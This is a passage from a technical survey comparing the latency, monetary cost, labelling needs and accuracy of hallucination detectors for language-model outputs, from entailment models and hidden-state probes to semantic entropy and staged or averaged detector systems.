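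The observer times are for fairly short inputs. The longest test input in RAGTruth has roughly 2,700 tokens, so the worked example, with 4,300, would take longer. The software also cuts inputs at 4,096 tokens and discards the end, where the response is. In the worked example, it would discard about 200 of the 300 response tokens before the probe could read them. A user could raise the limit, but Rathmayr and colleagues have no results for inputs that long.

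For an ordinary chatbot, most of these delays are small compared with the seconds it takes to write the answer. The slowest probe on the generator's states took 6.7 ms, or about 0.15% of the generation time, and that would be less than 1% even if the model wrote its answer in one second. The more elaborate probes were worth the extra milliseconds here, because the best of them had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.744 for the simplest probe.

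However, Salehmohamed and colleagues didn't time the same model without extracting its hidden states, so the comparison doesn't show how much delay, if any, extraction adds. They say their total covers generation, extraction and the probe. The totals equal the generation time plus the probe time, so the 4.33 seconds must already include any delay from copying the hidden states out of the model.

Running two detectors at once also saves less time than one might expect. Rathmayr and colleagues first estimated that a span detector and an observer on separate GPUs would take as long as the slower of the two. When they ran both on one machine with two A100s, the pair took 33% longer than the estimate. If the same slowdown applied to the 14-billion-parameter observer's 198 ms, the pair would take about 263 ms, compared with 279 ms for running one after the other.

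### What a check costs in money

In the best-known price comparison, from 2024, Tang and colleagues ran about 13,000 checks from LLM-AggreFact. The full set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4. They ran MiniCheck-FT5 on their own RTX A6000 and priced its time at $0.80 an hour, the rate for renting one, so $0.24 covers 18 minutes, or about 83 ms per check.

The 400-fold difference depends on which general model a user would otherwise pay for:

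| Detector | Cost of about 13,000 checks, 2024 |
|---|---|
| AlignScore | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | $0.24 |
| SummaC, simpler version | $0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | $4.75 |
| T5 trained on mixed entailment data, 11 billion parameters | $7.39 |
| Mistral-Large | $90.20 |
| GPT-4 | $107 |
| Claude 3 Opus | $165 |

GPT-3.5 cost about 20 times as much as MiniCheck-FT5, and Claude 3 Opus cost nearly 700 times as much. Entailment models are cheap when they are small, but the 11-billion-parameter one needed two GPUs and cost more than GPT-3.5. SummaC is an exception to the rule that cost rises with parameter count. It has only 60 million parameters but cost more than three times as much as MiniCheck-FT5, probably in part because its network, ALBERT, reuses the same weights in every layer.

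These prices will have changed, but readers can easily update them using the dataset's published statistics. The documents and claims contain about 7.7 million words, or roughly 10 million tokens, so GPT-4's $107 is about $10 per million tokens. At $1 per million, the same checks would cost about $10, or some 40 times MiniCheck-FT5's 2024 cost. At 10 cents, they would cost about $1, or four times MiniCheck-FT5's cost. A general model would match that cost only at about 2 cents per million tokens. A judge that writes out its reasoning before each verdict would cost more, because the user also pays for the reasoning.

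The way a system arranges its checks can affect the cost as much as the price per token does. Checking claims with GPT-4 cost $107 when they were left as written, $161 when they were rewritten to stand alone, and $212 when they were split into atomic facts. On the two sets of dialogue summaries, asking GPT-4 to judge all of a summary's sentences at once cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72, with similar accuracy. That saving largely disappears when each claim has its own retrieved passages, because the claims no longer share a document.

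The number of checks rises quickly when a system both splits responses and retrieves several documents. The short biographies mentioned earlier contain 26 to 41 atomic facts each, so comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. At the average costs above, MiniCheck-FT5 would need 11 to 17 seconds of GPU time, costing less than half a cent, while GPT-4 would have cost $1.07 to $1.69.

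The $0.24 figure assumes that a company pays for the GPU only while it is working. Renting one day and night at the same rate costs $19.20 a day. At GPT-4's 2024 price of about 0.8 cents per check, a company running fewer than about 2,300 checks a day would have spent less on GPT-4. If the general model costs a tenth as much, the break-even point rises to about 23,000 checks a day. A company can avoid paying for idle time if it already runs a GPU with spare capacity, which is easier with a small detector. At two bytes per parameter, a 0.4-billion-parameter entailment model takes up 0.8 gigabytes of memory, and an 8-billion-parameter observer takes up 16 gigabytes. A fitted linear probe is a file of 4 to 11 megabytes.

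### Who needs labels, and how often

The Vectara entailment model that Chuang and colleagues used for comparison has the largest training set of these detectors. Vectara has already trained it, though, so people who download it don't have to label anything.

| Detector | Labelled examples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's entailment model | 731,000 | existing datasets |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 35,000 | GPT-4 and an existing dataset |
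| Rathmayr and colleagues' observer probe | 15,090 | human annotators |
| Salehmohamed and colleagues' probes | 10,500, including validation data | Mistral 7B as a prompted judge |
| Obeso and colleagues' probes for three further models | 2,000 for each model | a language model with web search |
| Lookback Lens, the attention detector | 1,000 summaries or 2,655 answers | GPT-4o |

Internal-state detectors cost more than the raw numbers suggest. A probe needs far fewer examples, but they should resemble the responses it will check, and a company with unusual documents may have to produce them itself. At five minutes per response, an annotator would need 167 hours to label 2,000 responses and more than 1,250 hours to label 15,090. RAGTruth's labels are free to download, but a probe trained on them may do much worse on other kinds of text.

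A language model can act as the judge and supply the labels instead. At GPT-4's 2024 price, checking 2,000 responses of ten claims each would have cost about $165. Salehmohamed and colleagues labelled all their training data this way and call the approach distillation, because the probe learns to reproduce the judge's verdicts from hidden states. This saves money only if the probe then checks many more responses than the judge labelled. The probe also learns the judge's mistakes, and these can't be detected from its test score because the test labels came from the same process.

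Anyone who uses an entailment model on new kinds of documents should also label some responses, to choose a threshold and check whether the model works on those documents. A few hundred may be enough, since the model is already trained.

### Refitting after a model changes

A company that replaces its generator can keep an entailment model or an observer probe, but should recheck the detector's threshold if the new generator hallucinates at a different rate. It must refit a probe that reads the generator's own hidden states.

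Refitting such a probe takes little computing. Rathmayr and colleagues needed 14 to 50 minutes on an A100 to run 15,090 responses through each observer and fit the probe. The responses' labels describe the text, so they remain valid whichever model reads it. A company could likewise reuse its old labelled responses to fit a probe to a new generator. But the new generator's responses may contain different errors, so some new labels are advisable.

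Evidence suggests that switching to a new language model may not require many new labels. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for three more language models, using 2,000 annotated samples of each model's own text. With LoRA adapters, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.90 on long answers, close to the results for the two main models. These probes don't check whether a source supports the response. Training a probe to do that may take more examples, since it has to learn how the response relates to the source.

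An observer probe depends on the observer instead of the generator. Its inputs also have to follow the same template as its training data. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't test it on compressed versions of the observers, which many companies would want to use because they need less memory. But the company stores the observer's weights itself, so nobody can change them without its knowledge. It can keep the same observer through many changes of generator. Switching to a better observer takes under an hour of computing, plus a search for the best layer if the architecture is unfamiliar.

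### Storing hidden states and getting them out

Saving hidden states for later training or audits takes a lot of storage. Salehmohamed and colleagues kept all 32 layers for up to 96 tokens, with 4,096 two-byte numbers per token in each layer. That comes to about 24 megabytes per response and more than 350 gigabytes for their 15,000 responses. The 300-token response in the worked example would take about 79 megabytes, and a million such responses would take 79 terabytes. Rathmayr and colleagues found their training states too large to release and published only the fitted probes and the scores.

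Keeping only one layer's activations, averaged across tokens, reduces storage to about 8 kilobytes per response, or 8 gigabytes for a million responses. But a company that later wants a different layer, or a score for each token, has to run the responses through the model again. An entailment model needs only the source and the response, which most companies would store anyway.

A detector that reads hidden states during generation also needs software that exposes them. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a detector that compares the states of neighbouring layers at every token, so it uses hooks, pieces of code that copy values out of a running model. A probe on one layer needs to copy only that layer's states. Someone has to write the hooks for the serving software and check them after each update. Attention weights can be harder to obtain than hidden states, because fast implementations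 of attention avoid storing the full table of weights. A detector like Lookback Lens, which uses those weights, may therefore need a slower implementation or have to compute them a second time.

Running the finished response through the model a second time lets a probe read the model's internal states without hooks in the live system. But this adds a full forward pass, while probing during generation adds almost no computation.

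### Log-probabilities as a middle level of access

Some interfaces give no access to hidden states but return log-probabilities along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its chosen token and to the main alternatives. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) built a detector that uses only these numbers. For each token, it takes the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 alternatives, and adds five summary measures, such as how evenly the probability is spread and how the chosen token ranks. A recurrent network with 5 million parameters processes these 25 numbers per token in both directions. It then averages its output over the 15% of positions with the strongest response and converts the average into a probability of hallucination.

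On a 300-token response, this takes about $3 \times 10^9$ operations, over a thousand times more than a linear probe but about 11,000 times fewer than the small entailment model. The log-probabilities of a response take up about 12 kilobytes. The computation is this low only when the log-probabilities come from the original generation. In the main tests, Shapiro and colleagues obtained them by running existing responses through Llama 3.1 8B or another open model, and that forward pass takes as much computation as an observer's.

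According to the HALT paper, most modern interfaces return the 20 log-probabilities per token that HALT needs, but OpenAI's doesn't for GPT-6 Astra, so a buyer should check the particular model. HALT still works to some extent with fewer log-probabilities. Versions trained on 5, 10 and 20 per token had F1 scores of 0.635, 0.658 and 0.670 on a mixed benchmark.

Like probes, HALT has to be trained separately for each language model, because models differ in how confident they tend to be. A detector trained on Llama 3.1 8B fell from an F1 of 0.670 to 0.540 when it received log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, not far above the 0.507 for random guessing. Training a detector takes 10 to 25 minutes on an A100 and uses about 60,000 labelled responses, all from existing datasets.

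HALT's savings also come with lower accuracy at checking whether a source supports a text. On RAGTruth, HALT had an AUROC of 70.7 out of 100, and the base version of LettuceDetect had 82.6. HALT did better on reasoning problems, where an error may show up as uncertainty and there is often no source to compare with. For a company that already runs a span detector in 53 ms, saving most of that time is unlikely to justify the loss of accuracy. HALT makes more sense where milliseconds matter, or as a first signal for text that has no source.

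### The cheaper detector in different deployments

Long sources increase the computation that both an entailment model and an observer need. For a 40,000-token source and ten claims, the small entailment model uses about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations to score every claim against all 80 chunks. The 8-billion-parameter observer uses about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$, of which attention accounts for about 40%. If a search step selects five chunks per claim, the entailment model needs only about $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ operations, plus perhaps $0.8 \times 10^{13}$ for a small embedding model to index the source. That total is less than a thirtieth of the observer's, but the search may miss evidence. A probe on the generator's own states needs the same computation as before, because the generator has already processed the source.

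In an audit, a reviewer who has to cite evidence needs the passage that supports or contradicts each claim. An entailment model that scores chunks separately can supply the best-scoring chunk without extra computation, though it may be the wrong one. A probe returns only a score, so the reviewer still has to search the source, and a few minutes of their time cost far more than any of the forward passes above.

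The table compares small entailment models with internal-state detectors, except in the row on low volumes. A ready-made span detector such as LettuceDetect needs even less computing than a small entailment model when the source fits in its input. However, it marks words in the response and doesn't point to evidence in the source.

| Deployment | Cheaper detector | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, about ten claims per response | Small entailment model | Half the operations of an 8-billion-parameter observer, and no probe to fit |
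| Closed model, 30 or more claims per response | Observer probe, if suitable labels exist | It reads the source once, however many claims there are |
| Open model that the company runs and rarely changes | Probe on the generator's own states | Almost no added computing, and many responses share the cost of labelling |
| Open model that the company replaces every few weeks | Small entailment model | A new generator needs no new probe or labels |
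| Closed model, source of 40,000 tokens | Small entailment model with retrieval | It reads a few chunks per claim instead of the whole source |
| Open model that the company runs, source of 40,000 tokens | Probe on the generator's own states | The generator has already read the source |
| Audit that needs cited evidence | Small entailment model that scores chunks | It returns a passage for the reviewer to check |
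| A few hundred checks a day, no spare GPU | General model as a prompted judge | The company pays per check and not for an idle GPU |

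## Using entailment models and internal-state detectors together

A company can also combine the two kinds of detector. It can use an entailment model to help label a probe's training data, average two detectors' scores, or use a detector that needs little compute to select which responses a more compute-intensive one checks.

### Semantic entropy and the probes that predict it

Semantic entropy, which earlier sections used as a baseline, relies on entailment but not on a source. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the model may answer differently when asked again. It has three steps:

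1. The language model answers the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness.
2. An entailment model compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. The software calculates the entropy of the groups. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose we ask a model ten times when the Harwick Bridge closed, without showing it the source. If six answers mean 2019, three mean 2016 and one means 2021, the entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

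Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final hidden states. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages, so these results reflect how sure a model was of its answer, not whether a document supported it. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, its semantic entropy is 0 and the method misses the error.

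Writing ten extra answers is expensive. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, therefore trained linear probes to predict the entropy from a single answer:

1. The language model writes one answer with little randomness, and the software stores a hidden state from near its end.
2. The model writes ten more answers, and the software calculates their semantic entropy.
3. A threshold divides the questions into high and low entropy. The researchers chose the threshold that kept the values in each group closest to the group's average.
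4. A logistic regression learns to predict the "high" label from the stored hidden state.

Training this probe doesn't require knowing the correct answers. On question sets left out of training, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was about 2 to 11 points higher than that of probes trained directly on correctness labels. On questions like those in training, the two kinds of probe did about equally well. Sampling ten answers worked better than either, but took about ten times as much compute.

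The probe's scores also change when the model is given a source. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

There is less evidence that an internal-state detector can find unsupported text. Rathmayr and colleagues quote a published AUROC of 0.809 for semantic entropy probes on Llama responses from RAGTruth. The crude rule of flagging every business description had the same AUROC on Llama 2 13B's responses.

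### Does the probe inherit the entailment model's errors?

An entailment model can split answers that agree or merge answers that don't. For example, Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service was launched, and some answers gave "1998" while others gave "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the answers went into separate groups and made the answering model appear uncertain.

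Audits have found that entailment models sometimes separate answers with the same meaning and sometimes group answers with different meanings. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found the grouping 94% accurate on short answers, with most of the errors splitting up refusals that meant the same thing. *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs that a small entailment model had merged and found 8% clearly wrong. The problem is much worse for code. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), entailment put every response into one group for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts, so semantic entropy performed about as well as guessing.

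A probe can learn these errors if they follow a pattern. If the entailment model wrongly merges two answers by chance, the hidden state probably contains nothing that predicts the mistake, so the mistake mostly adds noise to the labels. But if the model regularly splits answers about dates wrongly, the probe can learn to give date questions high scores.

Kossen and colleagues found that probes can use the form of a question to predict entropy. One of their biomedical question sets contains many yes-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers. Probes on Llama 2 7B predicted entropy very well on this set, even from early layers, and the researchers think recognising yes-no questions was probably enough to do this. They didn't measure how often a probe repeats the entailment model's mistakes.

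Like semantic entropy, the probe misses answers that are consistently wrong. These answers get a "low-entropy" label in training, so the probe learns to pass them, and a better entailment model wouldn't change the label.

### Distilling source checks into a probe

Salehmohamed and colleagues' distillation study from April 2026 comes closer to detecting unsupported text, because its labels record whether a passage supports an answer. But the labels don't come from an entailment model. Salehmohamed and colleagues gave each answer two labels:

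- **A label from simple rules.** An answer counts as supported if it contains a reference answer or if its embedding is similar enough to that of one. If the passage can't answer the question, the model has to decline.
- **A label from a prompted judge.** Mistral 7B reads the passage, the question and the answer, and decides whether the passage fully supports the answer.

The probes were trained on the judge's labels. The two sets of labels differed most often on answers that were close to a reference answer but went beyond the passage, which are the cases where a support detector is most needed.

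The best probe's AUROC of 0.858 measures only its agreement with labels from the judge, Mistral 7B, and one result gives some reason to doubt those labels. Scoring answers by their similarity to the reference answers gave an AUROC of only 0.41 to 0.42, and reversing the scores would raise it only to about 0.59. That is surprisingly low for a method that uses the correct answers. Questions without a reference answer may explain it, but mistakes by the judge could too.

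The researchers suggest that a smaller model specialised in checking support could replace the judge. An entailment model is one such model, and labelling 15,000 responses of ten claims each with MiniCheck-FT5 would cost about $3 at its 2024 rate. The probe would probably learn some of MiniCheck's reliance on word overlap from these labels, because a language model's hidden states are likely to reflect how closely a response copies its source. Human labels on a few hundred test responses would show how much this matters.

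### Averaging two scores

In October 2026, Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the scores of their observer probe and LettuceDetect, the span detector:

$$s = 0.45\,s_{\text{span}} + 0.55\,s_{\text{probe}}$$

Here $s_{\text{span}}$ is the highest score that LettuceDetect gives to any token in the response. If LettuceDetect scores a reworded error at only 0.10 but the probe scores it at 0.85, the average is about 0.51, just enough for a flag. The table shows results on RAGTruth's test split.

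| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Average of these two | 0.924 | 0.820 |
| LettuceDetect, large, averaged with a probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.915 | 0.809 |
| LettuceDetect, base, averaged with a probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.899 | 0.776 |

Averaging works because the two detectors make different mistakes, most clearly on summaries. Even the smallest pair in the table has a slightly higher AUROC than the probe on the largest observer. Averaging also helps with generators that rarely hallucinate. On responses from the two GPT models, F1 was about 0.40 with the probe alone and 0.56 to 0.58 with the average.

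Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weight of 0.45 using the test data. With equal weights, AUROC hardly changes (0.924), but F1 falls to 0.804. More than half of the F1 gain over LettuceDetect alone therefore depends on that choice.

LettuceDetect is a span detector, so the result doesn't show that averaging a probe with an entailment model would help. The study ran MiniCheck on the same responses but didn't average its scores with the probe's. MiniCheck did so poorly on whole responses that it would probably add little. It might add more if it checked one sentence at a time and made different mistakes from the probe.

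Averaging may also be less effective than training one good detector. The average of the two scores reaches an AUROC of 0.901 when calculated separately for each RAGTruth task. Parchiev and colleagues' fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter judge, used alone, averages 0.929 over the same three tasks, although the two studies may differ in how they ran the test.

### Sending only suspect responses to a second detector

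Averaging the two detectors' scores requires running both on every response. A staged system costs less because it runs the expensive detector only on responses the cheap one selects.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contain a hallucination. A probe forwards 200 of them, including 90 of the hallucinated ones, to a second detector that correctly classifies 90% of hallucinated responses and 90% of supported ones.

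| | Second detector reads everything | Probe forwards 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the second detector reads | 1,000 | 200 |
| Hallucinated responses it receives | 100 | 90 |
| Hallucinated responses it catches | 90 | 81 |
| Supported responses it wrongly flags | 90 | 11 |

If the probe uses almost no compute, checking takes about 80% less compute overall. However, 10 of the 100 hallucinated responses reach the user without a second check, so improving the second detector can't catch them. The drop in false alarms is probably overestimated, because the estimate assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, and a confusing passage could cause both to make a mistake.

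Few of the probes in earlier sections would do this well. If the scores for hallucinated and supported responses were normally distributed with equal spread, catching 90% of the hallucinated responses while forwarding 20% of all responses would require an AUROC of about 0.96. A probe with an AUROC of 0.894 would have to forward about 37% to catch as many, so the saving would be 63%.

The first detector also has to use much less compute than the second. A probe on the generator's own hidden states easily meets this condition. But an 8-billion-parameter observer needs about twice as many operations as a small entailment model checking ten claims, so using it as a filter for that model would increase the total compute.

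Semantic entropy has the same problem when used as a first stage. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used it to decide when a small language model should pass a question to a larger one. If the small model writes ten answers per question and passes on 30% of the questions, the larger model has to cost at least 14.3 times as much per answer before the system saves money. For one pair, in which the larger model had about 12 times as many parameters, they concluded that sending every question to the larger model would be cheaper.

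### Why routing lowered F1 in the Grounding Probe study

Rathmayr and colleagues also tested a staged system. Its first stage combined LettuceDetect with simple measures of how similar the response was to the source. The system kept the resulting score if it was below 0.09 or above 0.79, and otherwise replaced it with the probe's score. On a larger set that included HaluEval, it kept the first-stage score in about 54% of cases.

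Compared with the large version of LettuceDetect alone, routing raised AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 but lowered the best achievable F1 by 0.026 to 0.042. Rathmayr and colleagues attribute the lower F1 to the mixture of scores. Responses settled by the first stage keep scores near zero, while the probe's scores are spread across the middle of the range, so no single threshold works well for both.

That explanation is probably incomplete. Any threshold between 0.09 and 0.79 leaves the first stage's decisions unchanged, so a user could choose one that suits the probe. Routing also discards LettuceDetect's score for the uncertain responses and relies on a probe with a lower F1. Averaging keeps both scores, which should be most useful for those responses. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the routing system used the extra similarity measures.

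Routing can work better with other detectors. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade of decision models that uses their confidence to determine when to call another model. The cascade beat the best single decision model by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of five hallucination types. It also matched or exceeded GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, at 1% to 3% of the cost.

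### Microsoft's service and HaluGate

Microsoft has used a staged system in its products. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, describe how it works:

1. Three detectors check each output against its source. One looks for names and other entities that the source doesn't contain, one is an entailment model, and one is a span detector.
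2. A set of decision trees, trained on about 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, combines the results into one score.
3. If the score is high enough, GPT-4 receives the detectors' findings and rewrites the output.
4. The service checks the new version and blocks it if it still appears to contain a hallucination.

Over a month of production traffic, the service sent only 3.2% of outputs to GPT-4 for rewriting. It blocked 0.58% of outputs, compared with 3.2% when it had no rewriting step.

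The service's accuracy is less clear. GPT-4 agreed with more than 80% of its flags, but GPT-4 had also labelled the training data. When a person checked 25 flags from a separate test, 15 were correct, and the rewriter had fixed 10 of those 15. Wang and colleagues don't report how many hallucinations the service missed in production. They also give no benchmark score for the combined detectors, so the benefit of adding the other two to the span detector, the best of the three, is unclear.

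HaluGate, an open-source system, uses entailment later in the process (vLLM, 2025). A classifier first skips prompts such as requests for poems. A span detector then marks unsupported words in responses to the remaining prompts, and an entailment model removes a mark if it finds that the source supports the words.

The span detector alone has an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are wrong. Even if the entailment model removed every false flag and kept every correct one, F1 would rise only to about 69%, because the entailment model checks only what the span detector flags. Neither HaluGate nor Microsoft's service reads a language model's hidden states, so their results don't show how well a probe would work as the first stage.
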